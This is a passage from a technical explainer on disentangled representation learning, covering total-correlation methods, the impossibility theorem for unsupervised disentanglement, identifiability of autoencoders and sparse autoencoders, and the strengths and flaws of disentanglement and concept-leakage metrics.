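The objectives of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE are the same if β = 1 + γ. The methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to calculate because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. FactorVAE trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real sets of latent values from shuffled ones. It makes the shuffled sets by randomly shuffling each latent's values separately across a batch of images, which destroys any dependence between latents. The estimate is the average of log[D/(1 − D)] over real sets, where D is the probability the discriminator gives that a set is real. β-TCVAE estimates q(z) from each batch with a weighted formula, which is biased but needs no second network.

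Kim and Mnih report better disentanglement than β-VAE for the same quality of reconstruction, and Chen and colleagues also found a better trade-off between the two. But low total correlation doesn't guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that latents containing only noise are perfectly independent. Latents can also be independent while each mixes several factors.

### Why independence is not enough

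Suppose that shape, s, and colour, c, are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, so that figures vary smoothly around an average. The neurons in case B output a₁ = (s + c)/√2 and a₂ = (s − c)/√2. Each output has a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because the outputs are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. They therefore have the same joint distribution as the outputs in case A, and the total correlation is zero in both cases.

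One artist might draw figures by choosing a shape and a colour, while another chooses a₁ and a₂ and works out the shape and colour from them. Both produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of images could show which pair of factors an artist used.

Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem is not limited to normal distributions. Their theorem has these premises:

1. There is more than one factor.
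2. The factors are continuous and independent, so their joint density is the product of their separate densities.
3. The learner sees only the data, with no information about the factors.
4. Any way of generating the data from the factors is possible.

The first two premises imply that there are infinitely many ways to turn the factors into new ones with the same distribution, in which a change in any old factor changes every new one almost everywhere. One can then adjust the process that generates the data so that the new factors produce exactly the same images. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the old factors is entangled with respect to the new ones. Since the data are identical, a method can't find a disentangled representation in both cases.

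The proof uses the rotation from the normal example. It converts each factor separately into a standard normal one, mixes them with a rotation or reflection, and converts each result back. Suppose shape and colour are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A figure with a shape of 0.9 and a colour of 0.5 becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). The average figure, (0.5, 0.5), stays where it is. So changing only the shape from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both new factors from 0.5 to 0.82. A simple rotation would have turned the square of possible values on its corner, which the total correlation would have detected, but the conversion restores the square.

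The theorem doesn't cover discrete factors, which is why total correlation could distinguish the cases when only four images were possible. It also doesn't show that learning without labels is hopeless in practice. The fourth premise is very permissive, and real images may come from processes in which mixed factors would be much more complicated than the true ones. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs inductive biases, meaning assumptions that make it prefer some solutions over others, and that these assumptions must fit the data. The separate noise in each latent of a VAE is one such bias.

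### The experiment with 12,000 models

The same team tested whether existing methods have suitable biases. They trained six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image datasets with known factors. For each method and dataset, they used six strengths of regularisation (the weight on the method's extra penalty) and 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten latents. They scored each model with several measures of disentanglement.

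No method was consistently best. On average, the method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Locatello and colleagues emphasise that the seed and the tuning mattered more than the method. This is true of the two combined, but the method's 37 per cent is still a substantial share.

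Large differences between runs would matter less if one could recognise a good run without labels, but neither the reconstruction error nor the other label-free scores were a reliable way to do this. The researchers also chose a method and its settings by their score on one run and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. On a new seed, with the same dataset and measure, the chosen model was at least as good in 80.7 per cent of trials. On a different dataset this fell to 59.3 per cent, not far above chance. Higgins et al. had suggested tuning β with weakly labelled data or by looking at the results. Both use human knowledge of the factors, so a β-VAE tuned in this way isn't fully unsupervised.

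Total correlation also turned out to be a less useful target than it seemed. Stronger penalties generally reduced it for the noisy latent values that the decoder receives, but usually increased it for the means, which researchers normally use as the representation. Noise can hide dependence between the means. If two means have a variance of 0.1 each and a correlation of 0.8, adding independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each lowers the correlation to 0.08 and the total correlation from 0.51 to 0.003 nats. Locatello and colleagues estimated total correlation by fitting normal distributions, which can't reveal dependence between uncorrelated latents, as in case B with four images. But they found largely the same pattern when they measured the mutual information between latents, which can detect such dependence.

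Finally, they tested whether disentangled representations make later tasks easier to learn by comparing accuracy after training on 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably require fewer examples. They are cautious about this result because few of their models were well disentangled. The task was also only to predict the known factors, and the datasets were mostly simple. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that these methods reliably separate factors without labels, but weaker evidence that separated factors are useless.

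### What extra information can do

A learner can avoid the theorem's limit if it has more than a set of separate images. Locatello and colleagues recommend settings with grouped examples, data that change over time, or an agent that interacts with its surroundings. Each setting requires an assumption about how the factors differ.

Suppose the learner sees pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. Between a blue circle and a red circle, the neurons in case A change by 0 and 1, while those in case B change by 0.71 and −0.71. A rule that as few neurons as possible should change within a pair favours case A. This assumes that each factor sometimes changes while the others stay the same. If every pair that differs in colour also differs in shape, the rule can't separate colour from shape. Someone also has to collect suitable pairs, which is a weak form of supervision even if nobody names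 the factors.

**Auxiliary variables.** iVAE, which Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses an additional observation for each image, such as which camera took it. It assumes that the factors are independent among images with the same value of this auxiliary variable, and that their distributions differ sufficiently between values. In the normal example, one camera might produce shapes with a variance of 4 and colours with a variance of 1. For that camera, the neurons in case B have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6, so they are no longer independent and the learner can reject them. If the camera's colours also had a variance of 4, the correlation would be zero and its images would not help the learner reject these neurons.

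**Changes over time.** Bengio and his colleagues noted that few factors tend to change between consecutive inputs, so a video can supply pairs automatically. Differences in how fast the factors change can also help identify them. Suppose shape and colour are independent, and the correlation between one frame and the next is 0.9 for shape and 0.1 for colour. In case B, the covariance between one neuron now and the other in the next frame is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, whereas the corresponding covariance between the true factors is zero. If shape and colour changed equally fast, the covariance would be zero in case B as well. Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka used the structure of time series to identify factors in 2016.

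**Separate mechanisms.** The factors can also differ in how they affect the data. If an image contains two objects in different places, moving each one changes different pixels. A mixed unit that moves both objects changes both sets of pixels, so it would break a rule that each unit should affect only its own pixels. A figure's shape and colour affect many of the same pixels, so separating them would require a different rule. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) describes a hierarchy of such criteria and shows that they can identify factors, or groups of factors, with few assumptions about how common each value is. This approach can work even if the factors are correlated in the data, but its assumptions about the mechanism may be just as hard to check.

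### Recent results for autoencoders and pretrained networks

Learned factors are identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions determine them, up to trivial changes such as reordering. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if training the model again gives the same representation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the factors that generated the data. A method could learn the same wrong factors every time, so statistical identifiability doesn't guarantee structural identifiability.

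Their result for structural identifiability replaces the permissive premise of the impossibility theorem with specific conditions:

- The factors are independent and not normally distributed.
- The process that turns factors into data is smooth and reversible, and roughly preserves distances, so that a small change in a factor always makes a similar-sized change in the data.
- The autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, and its decoder also roughly preserves distances.

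The condition on distances rules out the conversions in the impossibility proof. In the example with evenly spread shapes and colours, the figures (0.9, 0.9) and (0.99, 0.99) are about 0.13 apart, but their mixed versions are only about 0.03 apart. The conversions that remain are roughly rotations, which independent component analysis (ICA) can undo. ICA finds the rotation that makes the units as independent as possible, in practice by making their values as far from normally distributed as possible. It can't do this if the factors are normally distributed, because every rotation then gives the units the same distribution.

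Simple images can nearly meet the condition on distances. Moving a white square by one step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If its size also varies, a step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one, so distances are preserved only approximately.

Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the latents of an ordinary autoencoder, trained without a penalty on dependence between latents, on four datasets. They scored how far each unit carries a single factor on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.39 without ICA to 0.65 with it, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.58 for β-TCVAE. β-TCVAE did better on the only dataset of real photographs, scoring 0.51 against 0.44 for the autoencoder with ICA. They also used the known factors to select the best models, as had the earlier study they compared with. The results therefore show that good solutions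 exist, but they don't show that one could find them without labels.

Pretrained networks provide evidence about the statistical kind. In theory, if a language model is trained twice with perfect optimisation and unlimited data, its last-layer representations should be the same up to a linear transformation. Training does not determine this transformation because the output weights can compensate for it, just as one can rotate the activation space of a layer without an activation function.

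Nelson and colleagues compared independently trained pairs of models, including two versions of the language model Pythia-160M. After the best one-to-one matching of units, the average difference between the Pythia models was 0.219 of the diameter of the representation space. The best rotation reduced it to 0.150, but finding it required activations from both models on the same inputs. ICA, which treats each model separately, reduced the difference to 0.202, which is 25 per cent of the reduction achieved by the best rotation. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of images, the figure was 59 per cent. ICA therefore finds some axes that recur between training runs, but for the language model it leaves most of the difference that a rotation could remove.

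They also tried ICA on OpenPhenom, a large pretrained model for microscope images of cells, where differences between experimental batches can obscure biological effects. They trained classifiers to recognise cells in which a gene had been altered and tested them on new batches. Adding ICA to whitening, which removes correlations and equalises variances, slightly improved the results for all six genes. Adding a random rotation instead usually made the results worse, so the benefit came from the specific axes found by ICA. Because the true biological factors are unknown, the test doesn't show that these axes match them.

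### Identifiability of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders usually have more features than the layer has dimensions, so a rotation can't separate the features. Proofs that they can recover the true features rely on sparsity instead. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where features are so rarely active that an input almost never contains more than one. The autoencoder must also be large enough, and no two feature directions may point partly the same way. The one-feature case is a poor model of text, because a sentence can have a language, a subject, a tone and a grammatical structure at the same time. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features at once, up to a fixed limit, and doesn't require knowing the total number of features, but it adds further conditions, including at least as many data points as features.

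In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) require only statistical identifiability, meaning that two training runs should give nearly the same feature directions and activations, apart from order and sign. They prove that the same directions don't guarantee the same activations. For example, four directions in a plane might lie at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. An autoencoder that may use two features at a time can reconstruct the point (1, 1) exactly with activations of 1 at 0 and 90 degrees, or of about 0.73 at 30 and 60 degrees.

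To rule this out, they require the directions used by any two inputs to be nearly at right angles when taken together. In symbols, if D contains the directions and z is any set of activations for them, then

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ. The four directions violate this condition badly, because subtracting one reconstruction of (1, 1) from the other gives a z that is not zero although Dz is. The proof also assumes a low reconstruction error, varied activations and varied combinations of features. If two features always occur together, for instance, the autoencoder can't tell how to divide their contribution.

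In tests on activations from Pythia-160M, a standard autoencoder had 4,096 features and used 40 for each input. When the features of two runs were matched, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. The features active on the same input overlapped much less, with an IoU of 0.40, or about 23 shared features out of 40. Allowing negative activations raised the IoU to 0.63. Adding a penalty for violating the condition on directions then lowered it to 0.53, although the theory suggests that the penalty should help. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty raised the IoU from 0.52 to 0.59.

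A more powerful encoder gave almost perfect agreement between runs on artificial data, with an IoU of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error but an IoU of only 0.38. Nelson and colleagues suggest that training fails to find the best solution for this encoder. If so, meeting the conditions of the theorem more closely won't be enough without better training methods.

Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the features are correct. If a penalty favours an "animal" feature that stays inactive for dogs, every run could learn that same flawed feature.

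## How disentanglement is scored

Researchers who study disentangled representations often know which factors a representation should capture, because they generate their own test images and choose each figure's shape, colour and position. There is no such list of the features a sparse autoencoder should learn, so an "animal" feature that stays inactive for dogs is harder to catch. A disentanglement score compares the units of a representation with the known factors. Many such scores exist, and they can rank the same representations differently, mainly because they combine three properties in different ways.

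### Three properties

In an ideal representation, each unit carries only one factor, each factor sits in only one unit, and every factor can be recovered from the units. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) calls these properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, while *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) calls them modularity, compactness and explicitness. The first paper therefore uses "disentanglement" narrowly, to mean only that each unit carries one factor.

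A representation can have one of these properties without the other. If two units both store a figure's shape and a third stores its colour, every unit is pure, but shape is stored in two units. If a single unit stores s + 2c, where shape s and colour c are either 0 or 1, each of its four possible values corresponds to one combination of shape and colour. Each factor is then stored in one unit, but that unit is mixed.

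Carbonneau and colleagues consider completeness less important in practice than purity, because many factors need several units. Hue does because it runs in a circle, and a speaker's voice does because it includes pitch, speech rate and much else that even speech experts can't fully list. Completeness still matters to anyone who wants to remove a concept by switching off one unit, because a copy in another unit would preserve it.

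### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

To measure the three properties separately, Eastwood and Williams train one predictor per factor to estimate that factor from all the units. From each predictor, they get Rᵢⱼ, the importance of unit i for predicting factor j. For a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, Rᵢⱼ is the size of the unit's weight. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, Rᵢⱼ is the share of the trees' splits that use the unit.

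For K factors, the disentanglement of unit i is

Dᵢ = 1 + sum of Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ over all factors j, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / (sum of Rᵢₖ over all factors k)

A unit's disentanglement score is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average of the unit scores, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance, so units that predict nothing hardly count.

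Completeness reverses the roles of units and factors. For N units, the completeness of factor j is

Cⱼ = 1 + sum of Qᵢⱼ log_N Qᵢⱼ over all units i, where Qᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / (sum of Rₖⱼ over all units k)

Informativeness is the predictors' error, so a lower value is better. Some later work, including *DCI-ES* (2022), subtracts the error from 1 so that a higher value is better for all three scores.

In case A, one neuron carries shape and the other colour. Each neuron is important for only one factor, and each factor depends on only one neuron, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1. In case B, a linear predictor needs both neurons equally for each factor, so each P is ½ and disentanglement is 1 + 2 × ½ × log₂ ½ = 0. Completeness is also 0. The prediction error is zero in both cases because both factors can be recovered perfectly from either layer.

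The disentanglement score drops sharply when a neuron has even a little importance for a second factor. If each neuron has an importance of 0.9 for one factor and 0.1 for the other, its disentanglement is about 0.53. With three neurons, two of which encode shape equally, disentanglement stays at 1, but completeness for shape falls to 1 − log₃ 2, or about 0.37.

The base of the logarithm makes scores harder to compare between datasets. A unit that mixes two factors equally scores 0 if the dataset has two labelled factors, but 0.70 (1 − log₁₀ 2) if it has ten. Similarly, a factor encoded equally by two units has a completeness of 0.37 in a layer of three units and 0.70 in a layer of ten, so adding useless units to a layer raises the completeness score.

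The predictor also affects the result. A lasso tends to use one of several identical units and ignore the others. When Carbonneau and colleagues stored each factor in four identical units, completeness was 1.0 with a lasso and 0.4 with a random forest. With the lasso, pure noise also scored above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness, because the few weights not set to zero looked like specific links between units and factors. A disentanglement score therefore means little unless the prediction error is low.

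Eastwood and Williams compared several methods on 200,000 computer-generated images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour components. The methods included the VAE and β-VAE, which are the autoencoders with noisy latents described earlier, and InfoGAN, a generative network trained to give some of its inputs recognisable effects.

| Method | Disentanglement: lasso | Disentanglement: random forest | Error: lasso | Error: random forest |
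|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN has the lowest error of the three with the lasso but the highest with the random forest. The lasso, a linear predictor, can use only information that the units encode in a simple form, while a forest can also use curved relationships, such as an angle stored as a sine and cosine. The lasso's error therefore measures how accessible the factors are, and the forest's error measures whether they are present at all. *DCI-ES* therefore measures explicitness separately from informativeness.

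### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues, who introduced β-TCVAE, wanted a score that doesn't depend on a trained predictor. Their mutual information gap (MIG) uses I(u; v), the amount by which knowing unit u reduces uncertainty about factor v. For each factor, it compares the most informative unit with the runner-up:

MIG = average over all factors v of [I(best unit; v) − I(second-best unit; v)] / H(v)

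The entropy H(v) is the total uncertainty about the factor, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

If the four figures are equally common, each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. In case A, one neuron provides the full bit of information about shape and the other provides none, so the MIG is 1. In case B, the first neuron's value identifies the shape when it is 0 or 1.41. For the other half of the images, the value is 0.71 and either shape is possible, so the neuron provides half a bit on average. The second neuron also provides half a bit, so the MIG is 0.

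Chen and colleagues chose the gap to penalise rotated axes and duplicated factors. But the MIG doesn't measure whether the best unit also carries other factors. If one unit stores s + 2c and the other is constant, the MIG is a perfect 1, although the only active unit carries both factors. The MIG also uses only the two units most informative about each factor. Carbonneau and colleagues found a MIG of 0 whether a factor had two identical units or four, and also for an angle stored as a sine and cosine.

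The SAP score (Separated Attribute Predictability) uses the same kind of gap but measures how accurately each unit predicts a factor. The modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer looks at each unit's mutual information with all the factors:

modularity = 1 − (sum of I² over the unit's other factors) / ((K − 1) × I² for its best factor)

Case A scores 1 and case B scores 0, as they should. However, a unit that carries 0.010 bits about shape and 0.003 bits about colour scores 0.91, even though it is almost pure noise, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two amounts.

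These scores also require an estimate of mutual information, which usually means sorting continuous values into bins. Bin width affects the result, and a little noise can push values into neighbouring bins and lower a good representation's score.

### The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores

The oldest of these scores came with β-VAE itself. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, hold one factor fixed and check whether the units reveal which one it was:

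1. Choose a factor at random, such as shape.
2. Generate pairs of images that share a value of this factor, while all the other factors vary freely.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between them in each unit.
4. Average the differences over a batch of pairs.
5. Train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from these averages, and report its accuracy.

In case A, fixing the shape makes the first neuron's average difference zero, and fixing the colour does the same for the second neuron, so the classifier is always right. In case B, both neurons vary equally whichever factor is fixed, so the classifier's accuracy is 0.5, chance level for two factors.

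Kim and Mnih found a serious flaw in this score. A representation can get full marks even if it loses a factor entirely. Suppose the only factors are shape and colour, and one unit stores the shape but no unit stores the colour. The classifier can still always be right, because the fixed factor is shape when the shape unit doesn't vary and colour when it does. They showed a trained β-VAE that encoded position and size but ignored orientation, and it scored 100 per cent.

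Their alternative, the FactorVAE score, divides each unit's values by their standard deviation over the dataset and generates a batch of images that share one factor's value. It records only which unit varies least within the batch. The classifier assigns each unit to the factor for which that unit most often varied least, so there are no settings to tune. In the example with the lost colour, the shape unit is the only active one, so it varies least every time and the accuracy falls to chance.

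The β-VAE score can also overlook mixing when there are more than two factors. Let three units store s + c, c + p and p + s, where p is position. The second unit varies most when shape is fixed, the third when colour is fixed, and the first when position is fixed, so a linear classifier can identify the fixed factor with an accuracy of 1. But a linear predictor needs all three units equally to recover any factor, so Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score is 0. The FactorVAE score is 0.5, because two units tie for the smallest variation whichever factor is fixed.

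The scores for five simple layers show how the measures differ. These scores apply when the four images are equally common and every predictor and classifier is as good as it can be.

| Layer | Disentanglement | Completeness | Recoverable factors | MIG | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 1 | both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case B | 0 | 0 | both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape in two units, colour in a third | 1 | 0.68 | both | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
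| Shape in one unit, colour lost | 1 | 1 for shape | shape | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both factors in one unit, as s + 2c | 0 | 1 | both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A good score should be high for every representation that has the property it measures and low for every one that doesn't. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that existing measures fail even basic requirements like this.

### Rotated factors

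Whether the zero for case B is a mistake depends on the definition of disentanglement. Under the symmetry definition, case B is disentangled because shape and colour have separate directions. Chen and colleagues instead count unaligned units as a sign of entanglement. Carbonneau and colleagues disagree and think a good metric should find the right axes before scoring a representation. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that their disentanglement and completeness scores are not valid when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation. They could use the known factors to rotate the units into place, but they want to evaluate models that will be used without those factors.

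The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to label individual neurons needs alignment, so a low score for case B is useful. But the low score doesn't indicate a problem for a later layer that can take any weighted sum.

Rotation affects the scores differently. In *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), a rotated representation that preserves all the information scores 0.96 on the β-VAE metric, 0.40 on disentanglement, 0.17 on the MIG and 0.34 on the FactorVAE metric. A random representation scores about the same on the FactorVAE metric, at 0.33.

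### Agreement between scores

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, ranked them by six scores, and compared the rankings to test whether the scores agree. All the scores except modularity agreed strongly on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, and on two of its variants, but only mildly on the other four datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially closely, as did the MIG and disentanglement scores.

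The MIG and disentanglement scores agree closely, which is surprising because the MIG mainly measures completeness. Carbonneau and colleagues' explanation is that if a layer represents every factor and has exactly as many units as factors, then pure units can't duplicate one another, so the layer must also be complete. This need not hold when there are more units than factors. High agreement on layers with equal numbers of units and factors therefore doesn't show that the scores measure the same thing.

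Carbonneau and colleagues also tested how using a score to choose a model affects the choice. They trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and layer size on two image datasets, one of cars and one of toys, and ranked the models by each score. The correlations between rankings were often weak and sometimes negative, even between scores designed to measure the same property. Two researchers who tuned the same method with different scores would have chosen different models.

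Locatello and colleagues found much the same. They chose a method and settings by score, then compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. The selected model did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials when the same score was used to compare them, and in 62.6 per cent when a different score was used. When the dataset was also different, the figure was 54.9 per cent.

Rankings differ more between scores when the representations differ greatly in size. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) added BYOL, which learns high-dimensional representations by comparing altered copies of the same image. The rankings then often changed from one score to another. The scores themselves may explain part of this. Completeness, for example, depends on the number of units as well as on how they share the factors.

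A published ranking of methods therefore applies only to the score and datasets used to produce it. Readers should be especially careful when the same paper introduces both a method and a score, as the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE papers did. The researchers may have built both around the same idea of disentanglement, in which case success on the new score is weaker evidence than success on several others. Small differences between methods also deserve little weight, because results vary so much with the random seed.

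Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the three properties separately, for each factor, and over several runs. They consider Eastwood and Williams's scores, computed with a random forest, the best general choice. But the forest needs careful tuning, because overfitting exaggerates informativeness and lowers the other two scores. It was also by far the slowest option they tested.

### Why the scores need known factors

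All of these scores compare units with factors that someone has already identified. Besides labels, the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores require many images in which one factor stays the same while the others vary. Such images are easy to generate with a program that draws teapots but difficult to collect as photographs.

Without further assumptions, scoring disentanglement requires known factors. By the impossibility theorem, the same images can come from different sets of factors, so a score calculated from the images alone can't determine which set the units should match. Kim and Mnih write that, without known factors, the only workable check is to vary one latent at a time and look at the resulting images, which they find too slow and subjective for comparing methods.

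The list of factors also determines which units count as mixed. If a unit combines shape with an unlabelled texture, all of its importance falls on shape, and its disentanglement is 1. The texture only adds noise, which makes shape harder to predict. Chen and colleagues, for instance, left the type of shape out of their dSprites evaluation and treated it as noise.

Correlated factors cause a different problem. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose type and colour are separate concepts but often go together. A unit that represents only the fruit type "banana" will still help to predict "yellow", which lowers its disentanglement score. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that strict definitions of disentanglement often apply only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

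### Impurity in concept models

Concept bottleneck models reserve part of a layer for each concept on a fixed list. The concepts are labelled, but they are usually correlated. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) proposed two scores for such models. Both measure predictions with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

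The oracle impurity score (OIS) accounts for correlation between concepts. According to *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), it measures how well the representation of one concept predicts another, and compares this with how well the first concept's true values predict it. Suppose half of all figures are red, and 80 per cent of red figures but only 20 per cent of blue ones are squares. The true colour then predicts "square" with an AUC of 0.8, and a unit that represents only colour should do no better.

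A unit can detect colour perfectly and still fail this test. It might output 0.9 for a red circle, 1 for a red square, 0 for a blue circle and 0.1 for a blue square. A classifier can identify the shape from these values with an AUC of 1. The excess AUC of 0.2 is impurity, often called leakage, and measuring the unit's accuracy on colour would not reveal it.

Leakage can also be spread over several units. One unit might output 0 or 1 at random, while another outputs 1 only if that random value matches the shape. Neither unit reveals the shape on its own, but together they reveal it exactly. The niche impurity score (NIS) measures this kind of leakage. Computing it involves setting aside each concept's niche, the units most closely associated with that concept, and training a classifier to predict the concept from the remaining units. The score is the classifier's AUC, averaged over all concepts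 and over different cutoffs for niche membership. A score near 0.5 means the remaining units reveal nothing about the concepts, and a score near 1 means they reveal almost everything.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both scores to assess leakage, but the evidence for the NIS is mixed. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared a few pairs of models and found that the NIS tended to be lower where leakage was higher. A measure of leakage should be higher there, although a few pairs are not enough to show how often this problem occurs.

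Neither score measures which part of the image a concept unit depends on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested models on images with two objects, where changing one object should not affect the unit for the other. The units were affected much more in some models than in others, but the OIS and NIS indicated no impurity in any of them. Both scores compare the units' outputs with the true concepts, so they don't show whether a correct output depends on the right object or its neighbour.

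### Changing one attribute of an entity

None of these scores shows whether a network uses the information in its units. *RAVEL* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly in language models. It is a benchmark for methods meant to find where a model stores an attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in.

For example, a method might identify part of the model's activations as encoding which country Paris is in. A researcher replaces that part with the corresponding values for Tokyo. If the method is right, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Both results are necessary, because copying all of Tokyo's activations would change the language too, and changing nothing would leave Paris in France.

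The benchmark compares five families of methods on the language model Llama 2 7B. A version of distributed alignment search performed best. This method learns a rotation of the activation space and looks for an attribute along the new axes. Case B would therefore pass this test, even though its neurons score 0 for disentanglement. The methods separated some attributes better than others, and separate representations emerged gradually across the model's layers.

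The winning method has an advantage because its training objective covers several attributes at once, which resembles the benchmark's goal. Like the scores for image models, it also needs examples with known attributes. A good result shows that someone who knows what to look for can find directions that separate the country from the language. An unsupervised method might still miss those directions, and the model might have other attributes mixed into them.

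## How single meanings, separate factors and human concepts relate

Because case B can pass a test like RAVEL although both of its neurons mix shape and colour, separate factors and readable neurons are different achievements. Neither guarantees that a person will understand the result. Three questions about a representation can each have a different answer:

- Does each unit carry a single feature, whether or not people have a name for it?
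- Does each factor have exactly one place in the representation, either a unit or a direction, that the other factors don't affect?
- Can the person who needs the explanation name the parts and predict how they will change?

| Representation | Single meaning | Separate factors | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: one neuron for shape and one for colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Two identical neurons for shape and one for colour | yes | no, shape has two places | yes |
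| Colour on a screen, with one unit each for red, green and blue light | yes | yes | not easily |
| Colour on a screen, with one unit each for hue, saturation and value | yes | no | yes |
| Two identical neurons for a texture that nobody has described | yes | no | no |
| Case B, read along directions | no | yes | yes |
| Case B with two undescribed textures in place of shape and colour | no | yes | no |
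| One neuron that outputs s + 2c, with a key to its four values | no | no | yes |
| A layer in superposition whose features have no names | no | no | no |

A screen makes every colour from red, green and blue light, so units that each represent one of these lights separate the factors the screen uses. If the screen adds blue light to an orange patch, changing it from (1, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0.5), only the blue unit changes. In terms of hue, saturation and value, the same change moves the hue from 30 degrees to 0 and the saturation from 1 to 0.5. When a grey patch becomes white, all three lights change, but of hue, saturation and value, only value changes. Most people would find it easier to predict the effect of "brighter" than of "more blue light".

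The choice of factors also affects the scores. 3dshapes, a standard set of test images, has the hues of the floor, wall and object among its factors. A model with separate units for red, green and blue light would score lower on completeness for these images, because it spreads each hue over three units.

### From separate factors to an explanation

The case for disentanglement as a route to interpretability rests on a short argument:

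1. An explanation needs parts that mean something to the person who receives it.
2. A unit tied to exactly one factor of variation has such a meaning.
3. Separating the factors therefore explains the network.

The argument has some empirical support. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) cites earlier work on generative models which found that people's understanding of a representation was strongly linked to how disentangled it was.

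An explanation needs meaningful parts, but which parts are meaningful depends on who is reading it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of "intraepithelial", a term that a doctor may need but that means nothing to most patients.

A single factor may not have a meaning that people understand. Marconato and colleagues note that the causes of an apple's ripe appearance include biological processes that few people understand, while nearly everyone understands redness, which isn't one of those causes. A human concept may also combine several factors. *CoLiDR* (2024) builds concepts from groups of factors, whereas the concept model GlanceNets pairs each concept with one factor.

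Even if every factor had a familiar name, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the argument leaves out how the network uses its units. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to diagnose arthritis, and someone trains a separate β-VAE on the same X-rays. The β-VAE may have one latent for bone spurs and another for joint width, but this doesn't show that the classifier relies on either. Marconato and colleagues distinguish alignment, the match between the concepts in an explanation and a person's concepts, from faithfulness, the match between those concepts and the network's own representation, and a useful explanation needs both.

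### When a unit matches a person's concept

To define alignment, Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which controls one concept, and a display of the network's units. The person turns the knob for size, sees which unit changes, and names that unit "size". This works reliably if every unit in the explanation has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ)

Here Mⱼ is the unit, Gᵢ is the one concept it depends on, and Nⱼ is random noise. As Gᵢ increases, the average value of μⱼ must either always rise or always fall.

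Marconato and colleagues prove that dependence on a single concept is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment also requires the condition on μⱼ. For example, a unit could output 3, 1, 4 and 2 for objects of size 1, 2, 3 and 4. It encodes only size, and a random forest can recover the size perfectly, so the unit's disentanglement score is 1. But someone who makes the object steadily larger sees the output fall, rise and fall again. A unit that outputs 1, 4, 9 and 16 would be aligned.

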